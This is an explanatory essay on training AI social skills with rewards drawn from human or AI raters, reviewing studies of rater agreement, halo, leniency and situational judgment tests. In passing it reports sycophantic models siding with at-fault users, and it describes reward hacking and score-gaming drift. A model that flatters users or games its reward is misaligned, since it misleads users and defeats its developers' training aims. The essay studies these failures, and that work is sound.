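# Can reward signals teach AI models social skills that human raters judge unreliably?

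## What does it mean to reward a social skill?

In reinforcement learning, an AI model's outputs receive scores, called rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In mathematics or programming, a computer can often calculate the score by checking the answer. Empathy, collaboration and judgment have no answer key, so developers take the score from people's ratings, from a second language model that marks replies against a written rubric, or from a language model that plays the person seeking help and reports how that person feels. All three methods depend on somebody's idea of a good reply. Psychologists, teachers and employers have rated people on similar skills for about a century, and they have often found that raters disagree with each other and share biases.

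A user might write that she skipped her brother's birthday dinner for a night out with colleagues, told him only the next morning, and now finds him cold on the phone. She asks whether he is overreacting. One reply says that his coldness must hurt, that she is entitled to her own evenings and that he will come round. Another also says that his coldness must hurt, but points out that she left him waiting at a table and suggests that she apologise. A rater picks the better reply, and training pushes the model towards replies like it.

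People seem to rate soothing replies higher because they are nicer to receive. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eleven AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had found every poster at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. In three further experiments, 2,405 people received replies that either endorsed their conduct in a quarrel or disapproved of it. People rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, but those who received them were 10 to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. When they wrote to the other party, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who received disapproving replies.

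No participant saw the two kinds of reply side by side, so we cannot tell from the experiments how often a rater facing both would choose the soothing one. "At fault" here means judged at fault by the vote of a Reddit community, though the result held up when Cheng and colleagues used crowdworkers' verdicts instead. Still, if mending the quarrel counts as help, people gave higher ratings to the less helpful kind of reply.

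### Empathy, collaboration and judgment as assessors define them

Medical schools have to grade empathy, so their researchers have had to define it. *Professionalism and Empathy Assessment in Undergraduate Medical Students* (Rejjal, 2026), a review of 35 studies, separates understanding another person's perspective, feeling concern for that person, and the behaviour that conveys either one to a patient. Of these three, a rater can see only the behaviour.

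People's ratings of their own empathy are poor predictors of how others rate it. Hepner, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring empathy in OSCEs*, filmed 56 medical students in Geneva, each in an 18-minute consultation with a simulated patient (someone trained to play a patient). The students' ratings of their own empathy had no significant correlation with the simulated patients' ratings (0.16) or with those of an experienced communication teacher (0.18). *Physicians' self-assessed empathy levels do not correlate with patients' assessments* reports the same result for 51 practising physicians and 945 real patients. In the Geneva study, the simulated patients' and the teacher's ratings of the same consultations correlated at only 0.44. They may have been rating somewhat different things, since the simulated patients took part in the consultations and the teacher watched recordings.

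It is also unclear whether "empathy" as an inner trait means anything when applied to AI models. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) set the trait aside and study empathic communication, which they define as acknowledging a person's emotions and situation and responding sensitively, so that the person feels understood. Only empathy in this sense can be rewarded, because the score is given to the text a model writes.

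The OECD, which runs the PISA school tests, has the most detailed definition of collaboration. The Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) 2015* explains that the OECD tested how effectively a student can work with at least one other agent to solve a problem by sharing understanding and effort and pooling knowledge. The OECD combined each of four stages of problem solving (exploring, representing, planning and executing, and monitoring) with each of three collaborative tasks (keeping a shared understanding, acting on the problem, and keeping the team organised). This gives twelve component skills, including repairing a misunderstanding and prompting a teammate to do their part. Students worked with computer-simulated partners and chose each step from a menu, so examiners did not have to rate conversations, but they also could not observe how students converse.

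Judgment is the vaguest of the three. The National Research Council's *Situations and Situational Judgment Tests* (2015), written for the US Army, describes it as the ability to interpret, evaluate and weigh courses of action "appropriately and effectively", so the definition depends largely on what those two adverbs mean. Testers usually assess judgment with situational judgment tests. In one, a squad leader's tired soldiers want to sleep without putting up the tent, though it may rain. The candidate must choose between bribing volunteers with light duty, letting everyone sleep in the open, making the whole squad pitch in, or sympathising but insisting on the tent. Testers can score the answer by its agreement with experts or with the most common answer, so in practice good judgment means the judgment of whichever group supplied the key.

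The National Research Council also warns that such a test is a measurement method that can pick up many different qualities. In a meta-analysis it cites, tests of interpersonal skill predicted technical job performance (a correlation of 0.25) about as well as interpersonal performance (0.21), so a test can be useful to an employer even if it doesn't measure the skill it is named after.

### Knowing more than one can tell

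The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. A tacit skill is one that people can use, and often recognise, without being able to state its rules. Much of what we call tact or good sense seems to be tacit.

Richard Wagner and Robert Sternberg began building tests of tacit knowledge in the 1980s, as part of what they called practical intelligence. *Tacit Knowledge and Practical Intelligence* (Hedlund, Antonakis and Sternberg, 2002) describes the method. Researchers collect incidents that taught someone a lesson no manual contained. For example, an army company commander learned to handle a micromanaging superior by bringing him only the problems the commander could not solve. The researchers turn each incident into a scenario with several possible responses,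 ask people to rate every response, and compare the ratings with those of experts or with a theory.

Proponents report that the scores are only weakly related to IQ and predict performance beyond what IQ predicts. The scores explained an additional 32% of the variance in business executives' performance in a management simulation, but only 4 to 6% of the variance in leadership effectiveness among officers. Gottfredson (2003), in *Dissecting practical intelligence theory*, argues that the evidence "collapses" on inspection because it relies on selective reporting and a small set of poorly documented studies in five occupations. She disputes the claim that a general practical intelligence exists alongside ordinary intelligence. Even if she is right, people can still learn things at work that they struggle to put into words.

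Programmers can do little to capture a skill of this sort in written rules. Learning from feedback may avoid this problem, because the trainer need only recognise good behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made this an explicit aim in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained a simulated robot to do a backflip using about an hour of feedback from people who compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, so nobody had to describe a backflip in joint angles. Lambert makes the general point in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on this kind of training, where he says it is "far easier to judge than to generate".

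The argument seems to fit social skills especially well. Hardly anyone could write the rules for consoling a friend, but most people believe they know consolation when they see it. *SocialArena* (2026), an evaluation of social intelligence in language models, relied on this kind of recognition. It asked annotators to choose the more socially intelligent of two replies, and its guidelines explained the term with near-synonyms ("more emotionally intelligent, empathetic, persuasive, etc.") and worked examples. Instructions like these work to the extent that the annotators already have the skill.

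The case for learning from feedback is weaker when the skill is social. Almost anybody can see whether a robot has landed a backflip, but people may not know whether a reply was empathetic. In a pilot for *EMPA* (2026), a test of empathy over whole conversations, annotators rated replies from the standpoint of an assigned character and disagreed substantially. When the character was an elite climber or someone with a rare disease, they relied on stereotypes, and their own values and even their mood that day affected what they saw as supportive. Kumar and colleagues point to older experiments in which most people, asked to write a comforting message, produced only a moderately empathic one. They suggest that people who cannot write a highly empathic message may also fail to appreciate one. If so, judging empathy is not much easier than generating it, and the main argument for learning from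 feedback, which is that judging is easier, is much weaker here.

### How a judgment becomes a reward

The oldest of the three routes starts with comparisons. The model writes two replies to the same message and a rater says which is better. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, which assigns every reply a number, r. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

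P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The predicted probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of being preferred. If 70 raters in 100 prefer the soothing reply about the birthday dinner, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85 in that reply's favour. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The model can then score replies that no human has read.

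Christiano and colleagues allowed for rater error by assuming a 10% chance that the rater picks at random, so the predicted probability of a preference can never exceed 95%, however large the gap in reward. This accounts for errors that fall in either direction, but not for a bias that most raters share. If they favour the soothing reply because it is pleasant, its pleasantness raises r as though it were quality. Lambert makes a related complaint that a single number has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone and length with the effects of the rater's culture and the design of the rating screen.

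In the second route, an AI judge, usually a language model with a rubric, scores the reply. A rubric for the birthday quarrel might give 1 point for acknowledging the user's feelings, 2 for considering the brother's side, and 1 for suggesting a next step. The judge marks each item as met or not, and the reward is the share of points earned. The soothing reply gets 0.25 and the candid one gets 1. If the rubric instead gave the 2 points for supporting the user's choices and none for suggesting a next step, the soothing reply would score higher. Part of the disputed judgment has therefore moved from the rater to whoever writes the rubric, and the judge still has to decide what counts as considering the brother's side.

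The third route bases the reward on a simulated user's reported feelings instead of a judgment of the reply. A language model with a character and a backstory plays the sister in the conversation and reports how she feels, for example on a scale from 0 to 100. The reward is her final score or the change in her score. It depends heavily on the character, because the soothing reply will please a sister who wants to hear that she was right but may not please one who wants to reconcile with her brother. No human rates anything at this stage, though the language model learned how people react from human writing and, in most cases, from earlier training on human ratings.

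Training works much the same way whatever the source of the reward. The model writes several replies to a message, each reply receives a reward, and the algorithm makes the replies that beat the average more likely and the others less likely. This is repeated over many messages. Because the aim is the highest average reward, a modest preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. If raters favour the soothing reply 70 to 30, that reply gets the higher reward, and a model trained only to raise reward will end up giving it nearly every time. Developers usually limit this with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Christiano and colleagues also kept collecting new comparisons during training, because an agent can otherwise find and exploit weaknesses in the reward model, which researchers call reward hacking.

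### Reliability, validity and agreement

Reliability is how consistent ratings are across raters or occasions, and validity is how well they reflect the intended skill. Most studies of raters report reliability because checking it requires only a second rater.

Suppose two raters each read the same 100 pairs of replies to quarrels like the one above, and choose as follows.

| | Rater 2 chooses soothing | Rater 2 chooses candid |
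|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chooses soothing | 70 | 10 |
| Rater 1 chooses candid | 10 | 10 |

The two raters agree on 80 of 100 pairs. But each chooses the soothing reply 80% of the time, so two people choosing blindly at those rates would be expected to agree on 68 pairs (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, the most common agreement coefficient, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieve. Here it is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and values near 0 mean little or none beyond chance. If each rater had split their choices evenly and they had still agreed on 80 pairs, kappa would be 0.60.

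Other coefficients measure agreement for other kinds of data. Weighted kappa counts near misses on a scale as partial agreement, Fleiss' kappa allows more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha allows missing ratings as well. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the things rated.

How much raters agree depends heavily on the question. For *SAVOIR* (2026), a method for training AI models, five experts judged the social strategy of such models and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. In Kumar and colleagues' work, experts' median weighted kappa was 0.76 on whether a reply tries to explore the other person's experiences and feelings, but 0.29 on whether it communicates an understanding of them. Careful preparation can help a lot, even with lay people. For *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two lay people studied worked examples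 and descriptions of the scale points and took a comprehension check before scoring 191 pieces of AI advice. Their weighted kappas ranged from 0.79 to 0.89.

Adding raters is the other standard remedy. Rejjal reports that pooled ratings of medical students' professionalism had a reliability of about 0.7 with eight raters and above 0.8 with twelve or more. The Spearman–Brown formula, which relates the reliability of an average to that of the individual ratings, implies a reliability of only about 0.23 for one of those eight raters alone. But averaging removes only the errors that differ from rater to rater, not those that raters share, such as general leniency or a tendency to let one good impression raise every score.

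Coders can also agree closely on a measure whose validity is doubtful. In Geneva, Hepner and colleagues used strict definitions to code what students said in response to signs of distress, and two coders reached a kappa of 0.80. Yet the number of empathic responses correlated at only 0.27 with how empathic the people playing the patients had found the student. It correlated more strongly with the teacher's impression, at 0.56, but the teacher had been one of the coders.

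In the extreme case, raters agree perfectly and are still wrong most of the time. Suppose that the candid reply would have served the user better in all 100 quarrels, but both raters, without noticing, always choose the longer reply, which is the soothing one 70 times. They agree on every pair, so kappa is 1, but they are wrong 70 times out of 100. Adding a thousand raters with the same habit would change neither figure, and a reward model fitted to their choices would score longer replies higher. Only evidence from outside the ratings, such as whether the brother and sister are speaking again a month later, could expose the mistake.

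## How well do human raters agree about empathy, collaboration and judgment?

Raters of social skills rarely come close to perfect agreement. The longest record of rater agreement comes from workplaces, where researchers have spent decades comparing two supervisors' ratings of the same employee. Job performance is broader than any social skill, but supervisors, like raters of social skills, work from a general impression and usually have no answer key.

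*Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996), a meta-analysis by Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, found an average correlation of 0.52 between two supervisors' ratings of overall performance. Psychologists treat this as the reliability of one supervisor's rating. About half of the variation in the ratings reflects what a second supervisor would also see, and the rest comes from the individual rater or from chance. Reward models learn from choices between pairs. If ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.52 means two supervisors would put two randomly chosen employees in the same order about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

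*An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024), by Zhou and colleagues, pooled 132 samples and found a higher reliability of 0.65. At that level, two raters would put a pair of employees in the same order about 73% of the time. Part of the difference seems to come from how the studies were weighted. The 1996 analysis weighted them by size, and a single study that Hannah Rothstein published in 1990 supplied most of the employees. Zhou and colleagues also took account of how much results vary between studies. When results vary a lot, even a huge study is a poor guide to other workplaces, so their method gives it a weight closer to those of smaller studies.

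Reliability also depends on the type of job. Zhou and colleagues found a reliability of 0.68 for non-managerial jobs and 0.57 for managerial ones, and they advise against quoting a single average. The employees rated in Rothstein's study were supervisors, which may be another reason the 1996 figure was low. Much of a manager's work is handling people and making judgment calls, so 0.57 is probably the better estimate of how reliably people rate social skills. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging four such raters would raise the reliability to 0.84.

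The 1996 analysis also found that supervisors were always more consistent with themselves than with each other. A rater who gives the same answer twice may only be repeating a personal view. Supervisors agree even less with employees' ratings of themselves than they do with each other. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, which pooled 115 samples, found a correlation of 0.22 between self-ratings and supervisor ratings.

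### Empathy in 200 conversations

Kumar and colleagues studied agreement about empathy in much finer detail. They used 200 conversations, 50 from each of four collections, in which one person describes a problem and another tries to help. Each collection has its own rating scheme, and the four schemes contain 21 questions in total. Some questions are about what the supporter did, such as whether they gave practical advice. Others are about what the supporter understood, or how the reply would make the other person feel.

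Three groups answered the questions. The experts were two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them, and all three co-wrote the paper. The crowdworkers were recruited online, between one and eleven per conversation, and most of their ratings came from earlier studies. The AI judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though most of the analysis uses Gemini's ratings.

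The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the AI judge and the experts, and 0.33 between the crowdworkers and the experts. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowdworkers, but its table of results supports 0.33.) Agreement varied widely between questions, as this selection shows.

| What the question asks about the reply | Experts with each other | AI judge with experts | Crowdworkers with experts |
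|---|---|---|---|
| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explores the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encourages the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Would make the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Expresses warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Dismisses the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Shows understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
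| Validates the person's emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Communicates an understanding of the person's experiences | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, and much less about whether a reply communicated understanding. Agreement on understanding was 0.62 for one pair of experts, but only 0.26 and 0.29 for the other two pairs. One expert seems to have interpreted the question differently from the other two. More ratings from the same three experts could help if each were a little careless, but would not fix a difference in interpretation.

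Crowdworkers matched the experts well on only one of the 21 questions, the one about warmth. They gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21. In one conversation the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as everybody's. Of the four crowdworkers, one thought it validated the person's emotions, one thought it encouraged elaboration, one thought it showed understanding, and only one called it dismissive. In 48% of the conversations that the experts marked as dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding in the same replies. No two experts disagreed in this way.

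Kumar and colleagues suspect that lay raters give people credit for meaning well, but they acknowledge that the crowdworkers may just have made less effort. The crowdworkers for one collection had up to an hour of training and feedback on 100 practice ratings, yet they still fell short of the experts, even on whether a reply explores the person's feelings. Averaging the ratings of several crowdworkers did not close the gap with the experts either.

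The AI judge's 0.60 and the experts' 0.58 are not quite comparable. The researchers compared individual experts with each other, but they compared the AI judge with the median of all three experts, which is a steadier target than any one of them. This probably helps explain why, on communicated understanding, the AI judge's agreement with the experts was 0.59 while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.29. The AI judges' prompt also contained a guide to empathic communication and three examples that the experts had already scored, while the experts had only a brief overview of the schemes.

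The AI judges were worst at spotting dismissal. None of the three models scored above 0.17 on that question with any of the prompts the researchers tried. Dismissing someone's feelings is among the worst things a supportive reply can do, and a reward from one of these judges could miss it. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Nine questions, perhaps two or three answers

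The questions within a scheme also overlap more than their wording suggests. In one scheme, experts rate to what extent a reply would make the person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen, and also answer questions about emotional support, practical advice and effort. Kumar and colleagues checked how well an expert's score on each question could be predicted from the same expert's other scores. They used the variance inflation factor, 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in one score that the others account for. A factor above 10 means that the other scores account for more than 90% of the variation. Eight of the nine questions had a factor above 10, as did all three questions in another scheme, which were meant to separate empathy from relevance and fluency.

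Feeling accepted and feeling cared for may go together, or a rater may base all nine scores on one impression. Either way, a developer who adds the nine scores gets much less information than nine separate measurements would give. The overlap also affects the overall median, because this scheme supplies nine of the 21 questions and its experts agreed fairly well. The median for the other twelve is about 0.51.

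For six of these questions, the recipients (the people who had described their problems) also rated how the reply made them feel. Experts' median agreement with recipients was only 0.11, compared with 0.33 for crowdworkers. The experts agreed with each other, at between 0.55 and 0.65, about how a reply would make someone feel, but they poorly predicted what that person would report. Some of this disagreement is a difference in level, because recipients mostly gave scores of 5 to 7 out of 7, and weighted kappa falls when a rater puts replies in the right order but scores them all lower. Kumar and colleagues suggest that politeness may have inflated both the recipients' and the crowdworkers' scores, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. They may be right, but if the question is how the recipient would feel, the experts' consensus probably shouldn't outrank the recipient's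 own answer without further evidence.

The experts might also agree more with practice. Researchers in communication normally train raters together until they reach a set level of agreement. Kumar and colleagues skipped that step, so they regard their agreement figures as a lower bound. All of the conversations were between strangers.

### Collaboration, from ten discussions

There is much less evidence on collaboration. *CLARA* (Xie, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes software that transcribes group discussions and uses a language model to assess them. To check the model's assessments, the team asked education researchers to score ten discussions from 0 to 100 on seven dimensions. The team dropped one of the four raters after a calibration review, leaving two or three per discussion.

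Raters agreed most about conflict, meaning how the students handled contentious moments (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.73). Alpha was 0.57 for what each person contributed, 0.53 for communication, 0.47 for progress towards the group's goals and 0.30 for emotional climate. It was only 0.11 for context (the who, why and where of the collaboration) and −0.09, slightly worse than chance, for compatibility (how well the members' working styles complemented each other). Raters can find signs of an argument in a transcript, but they have to infer from scattered remarks whether two people's working styles suit each other.

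Xie and colleagues also report an overall alpha of 0.64, which overstates how well the raters agreed. It pools all 70 scores, so it also reflects their agreement that groups score lower on conflict (47 on average) than on climate (76). Six of the seven dimensions had an alpha below 0.64, and the average across all seven is about 0.37.

Two raters' scores differed by an average of 10.9 points for conflict and only 7.9 for climate, but alpha was higher for conflict because the discussions varied far more in how they handled it. Agreement coefficients measure raters' differences relative to the differences among the things they rate. If training makes a model's replies all similarly warm, raters will therefore agree less about which is warmer, even if they are as careful as before.

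Adding the language model as another rater left the overall alpha almost unchanged. On average, its scores differed from the human average by 8.8 points, while two humans' scores differed from each other by 10.3. But the model tended to give middling scores, which are seldom far from anyone else's. Its ranking of the discussions is better evidence of agreement, and on conflict that ranking had a correlation of 0.77 with the human one.

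Ten discussions are too few to support firm conclusions, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. The 95% confidence interval for the overall alpha is 0.45 to 0.76, and the figure for each dimension uses only a seventh of the data. The difference in agreement between conflict and compatibility is probably real, but I would not rely on the order of the dimensions in between.

### Judgment, scored against a panel

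Most situational judgment tests take their answer key from a panel's opinions. *Evaluation of Situational Judgment Tests in student selection in Indonesia* describes a typical procedure. A panel of 102 experts and 20 medical students reviewed 112 scenarios and rated several possible actions for each on a four-point scale of appropriateness. The designers kept an action only if at least 70% of the panel placed it on the same side of the scale. They kept 412 actions and dropped 176.

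The designers discarded 30% of the questions because experienced people could not agree on whether an action was even appropriate. This is sensible in an exam, where nobody wants to fail a candidate over a question that examiners disagree about. But the finished test covers only the part of judgment on which experts agree, so we can learn little about the rest from its reliability.

The reliability that test designers usually report is also of a different kind. Cronbach's alpha, a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha, measures whether candidates who do well on some questions also do well on the others. *Situational judgement testing at different stages of undergraduate medical training* (Sahota, Tiffin and colleagues, 2025) reports Cronbach's alpha for three tests that British medical students took, all with keys based on expert consensus. Alpha was 0.81 to 0.86 for the test at application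 and 0.84 to 0.85 for the one near graduation, but only 0.52 to 0.54 for a shorter test that Nottingham's medical school set in the second year.

Sahota and colleagues then checked which tests predicted lapses in professional conduct among 705 Nottingham students, about 65 of whom had at least one on record. Nottingham's test predicted lapses best, although it was the least reliable, perhaps partly because its questions were specifically about professional conduct. A student who scored one standard deviation higher on it had 36% lower odds of a lapse, and 32% lower after adjustment for academic and cognitive performance. The graduation test did about as well before adjustment (34%), but its adjusted result could have been due to chance. The test at application did not significantly predict lapses. The lead author decided which reported concerns counted as lapses, without seeing the scores,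 so the outcome also depended on human judgment.

Situational judgement tests predict later performance, but only modestly. In *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education*, MacIntosh, Henning and colleagues (2026) pooled 100 results from tests in which candidates write or speak their own answers. The average correlation with later measures of interpersonal or professional performance was 0.22, rising to 0.32 when those measures covered much the same qualities as the test. They also cite an earlier meta-analysis, almost entirely of tests with fixed options, that found an average correlation of 0.32. A correlation of that size accounts for about 10% of the variation in the outcome. The lead author works for a company that sells such tests, though most of the co-authors do not use them.

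Noise in the outcome lowers these correlations. If the outcome were a supervisor's rating with a reliability of 0.65, a correlation of 0.32 would imply about 0.40 with a perfectly reliable rating. However, only seven of the 100 results in the meta-analysis concern measures of behaviour or professionalism, and many of the others are scores from interviews or workplace evaluations. Any bias that the panel and the later raters share will raise the correlation without making the key more correct.

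The main objection to consensus keys is that a panel can agree and be wrong, and a second panel may not even agree with the first. Beesley, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *Situational judgement tests*, gave ten official practice questions to 49 senior doctors who worked closely with new graduates. For each question, the doctors ranked five actions by appropriateness. Their most common order matched the official key on only four questions. On one of the other six, it swapped the key's first and last actions.

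That result sounds worse than it is, because five actions can be ranked in 120 different orders and only six of the 49 doctors chose the reversed one, while four chose the official order. Real tests also give credit for near misses. But more than half of the doctors agreed with the key on only one question in ten, so a candidate who loses marks on the other nine may be answering as many of the doctors did.

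### Giving credit for disagreement

Script concordance tests account for disagreement in their scoring. Doctors use them to test reasoning under uncertainty, and they are named after the mental "scripts" that experienced doctors have of how illnesses unfold. In an example from *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018), a 63-year-old woman arrives with weakness on her left side. The candidate is considering a brain abscess, then learns that she had dental work a month ago, and must rate how this changes the likelihood of an abscess, from −2 (practically ruled out) to +2 (practically certain), with 0 for no change.

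The panel answers the same questions as the candidates, and each answer earns credit according to how many panellists chose it. Suppose 9 of 15 panellists choose +1, 4 choose 0 and 2 choose +2. A candidate then earns 1 point for answering +1, 4/9 of a point for 0, 2/9 for +2 and nothing for either negative answer. Unlike the Indonesian procedure, this scoring method keeps questions on which reasonable experts differ.

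In *Script Concordance Tests*, Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) openly assume that close agreement with the panel corresponds to the best use of the information. Some evidence supports this. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, fourth-year students averaged 68.9 against 64.0 for third-years, and thirteen general practitioners scored 70.4 against 64.9 for a group of students. The three tests that Lubarsky and colleagues examined had Cronbach's alphas of 0.79 to 0.90. But rising scores show only that doctors answer more like other doctors as they train, which would also happen if the profession shared a mistake.

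A more practical weakness of the scoring is that it can reward giving the same answer to every question. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage, in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, found that a candidate who answered 0 throughout would have beaten most of the actual test-takers, and they advise against this way of scoring. Their data came from a panel of only eight, so Lubarsky and colleagues repeated the analysis on three tests with panels of at least 15. Answering 0 throughout scored between 52 and 53 points on these tests, well below the average of about 68 on two of them. On the third, it slightly beat the medical students' average of 51.6 but fell short of the 71.2 averaged by qualified doctors in training.

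Lubarsky and colleagues found no sign that real candidates used the trick. But if a developer used such a key as the reward for a weak model, reinforcement learning would strengthen any drift towards the midpoint that raised the average score, even if nobody had thought of the trick. For now, the tests are used to evaluate models. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, includes 750 script concordance questions from ten datasets, with partial credit based on the panels' answers.

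### Which parts raters agree on

Across the three skills, raters tend to agree about whether something happened, such as whether a reply asks a question or gives advice, or whether a group dealt with an argument. When the act is clear enough, agreement can be almost perfect. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians read 95 simulated consultations and judged whether an AI model had given in to the patient, and their kappa was 0.94.

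Raters agree less when they have to infer something the text doesn't state, such as whether a supporter has understood the other person or whether two students' styles fit together. On questions of judgment, panels often agree on whether an action is acceptable but disagree about exactly how to rank several actions.

The main exception is the overall impression. Experts agreed moderately well about how supported a person would feel, even though no one can read that directly from a transcript, and supervisors agree about as well on overall job performance. Raters seem to share a rough sense of what is good and bad overall, but to disagree more when they rate its separate parts. I expect a reward model to have the same difficulty, since it learns only from their ratings.

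Raters who agree on what a reply contains may still disagree on whether it is good. One of the schemes in Kumar and colleagues' study counts practical advice as a form of support, while another lists unsolicited advice alongside dismissing the person's emotions. The experts' kappas were high under both, at 0.77 and 0.69, because they rated only how much advice the reply contained. A developer could build a very reliable reward from either scheme, but if someone described a quarrel with her brother without asking what to do, the first reward would train a model to give advice and the second would train it not to.

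## What do halo and leniency do to ratings, and do AI judges share them?

Some disagreement between raters follows regular patterns, two of which psychologists had described by 1922. One is leniency or severity, where a rater scores everyone too high or too low. The other is halo, where a rater's overall impression of someone affects the scores for separate qualities, so a nurse who is kind to patients also gets high marks for her paperwork. In 2026, researchers tested AI judges for both errors using methods psychologists had developed for human raters.

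### True and illusory halo

The psychologist Edward Thorndike made halo well known in 1920, although Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, find mentions of it from as early as 1909. One of Thorndike's examples was a judge who had rated 137 aviation cadets. According to an early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, the judge's scores for intelligence correlated at 0.64 with those for character, 0.58 with leadership and 0.51 with physique. The correlation between intelligence and physique seems implausibly high. Thorndike concluded that raters could not separate a person's qualities and score each one independently.

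The correlation between intelligence and leadership is weaker evidence of a mistake, because the two may really go together. Psychologists call a real link between qualities true halo, and a link that exists only in the rater's scores illusory halo. High marks for both qualities could reflect either. In *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, Viswesvaran and Ones point out that ratings of the different parts of job performance are positively correlated, and that individual raters' halo cannot explain all of the correlation.

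Experimenters can separate the two kinds if they know how strongly the qualities are actually correlated. Berman and Kenny (1976), in *Correlational bias in observer ratings*, found that people's assumptions about which traits belong together distorted their ratings by about the same amount whatever the real correlation was. *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* (1988) describes a videotape experiment in which raters exaggerated the links between qualities only where the real links were weak, and only extreme differences in the real links produced reliable differences in the ratings. The results differ for strongly related qualities, but in both experiments raters overestimated the connection between weakly related ones.

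Careless rating makes halo harder to detect, because random errors lower the correlations that halo raises. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* uses this to explain why some studies found weaker correlations in the ratings than in reality, even though halo may well have affected the raters. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the real correlations. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) proposed a moratorium on using measures of halo to evaluate ratings in applied research.

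An employer also can't solve the problem by dropping the raters who are prone to halo. *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater* (Murphy and Anhalt, 1992) measured the same raters' halo more than once. When the behaviour being rated changed, the correlation between one measurement and the next was only about 0.20.

### How much of a rating describes the rater

Researchers can estimate how much of the variation in a set of scores comes from the people rated and how much from the raters. If two supervisors each give two nurses a score out of 10 for how they treat patients, the scores may vary because the nurses treat patients differently or because the supervisors score differently.

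| | Ana | Ben | Supervisor's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Supervisor 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Nurse's average | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 |

The overall average is 6. Supervisor 1 is lenient by 1 point and supervisor 2 is severe by 1 point, while Ana is half a point above the average and Ben half a point below. We would therefore expect supervisor 1 to give Ana 6 + 1 + 0.5 = 7.5. The actual score is 9, which leaves 1.5 points unexplained, and the predictions for the other three scores are also off by 1.5 points. Squaring the deviations and adding them up over the four scores gives 4 for leniency, 1 for differences between the nurses and 9 for the unexplained part, a total of 14. Differences between the nurses account for only 7% of the variation, and leniency accounts for 29%. The other 64% is either a supervisor's personal view of a particular nurse or chance.

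Researchers need several scores from each supervisor for each nurse to tell the supervisor's personal view of that nurse from chance. If supervisor 1 scores Ana high on patience, teamwork and record-keeping, and supervisor 2 scores her low on all three, the difference is unlikely to be chance. Saal and colleagues report that researchers often interpret this stable personal view as halo, though some have called that an oversimplification. Real studies use hundreds of people and correct for the noise that makes such a small example unreliable.

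Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, used a related method on two groups of 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Each manager received scores on three dimensions from two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and themselves. The manager's performance accounted for 21% of the variation in scores in the first group and 25% in the second. Individual raters' tendencies accounted for more than twice as much in both groups (62% and 53%), and random error accounted for 11% and 18%.

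These results look worse than the correlations of 0.52 and 0.65 between two supervisors' ratings in the meta-analyses of job performance. This is probably partly because most of these raters were not supervisors and each score covered one dimension instead of overall performance.

Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, analysed only supervisors' ratings, covering 392 managers at a British manufacturer and 342 at a range of other British firms. Rater-related effects accounted for more than 49% of the variation in both samples. At the manufacturer, 70% of the variation in a single supervisor's scores for a dimension came from rater effects and 29% from the manager's general performance. When the researchers averaged all the scores, including those of different supervisors, rater effects and general performance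 each accounted for about half of the variation.

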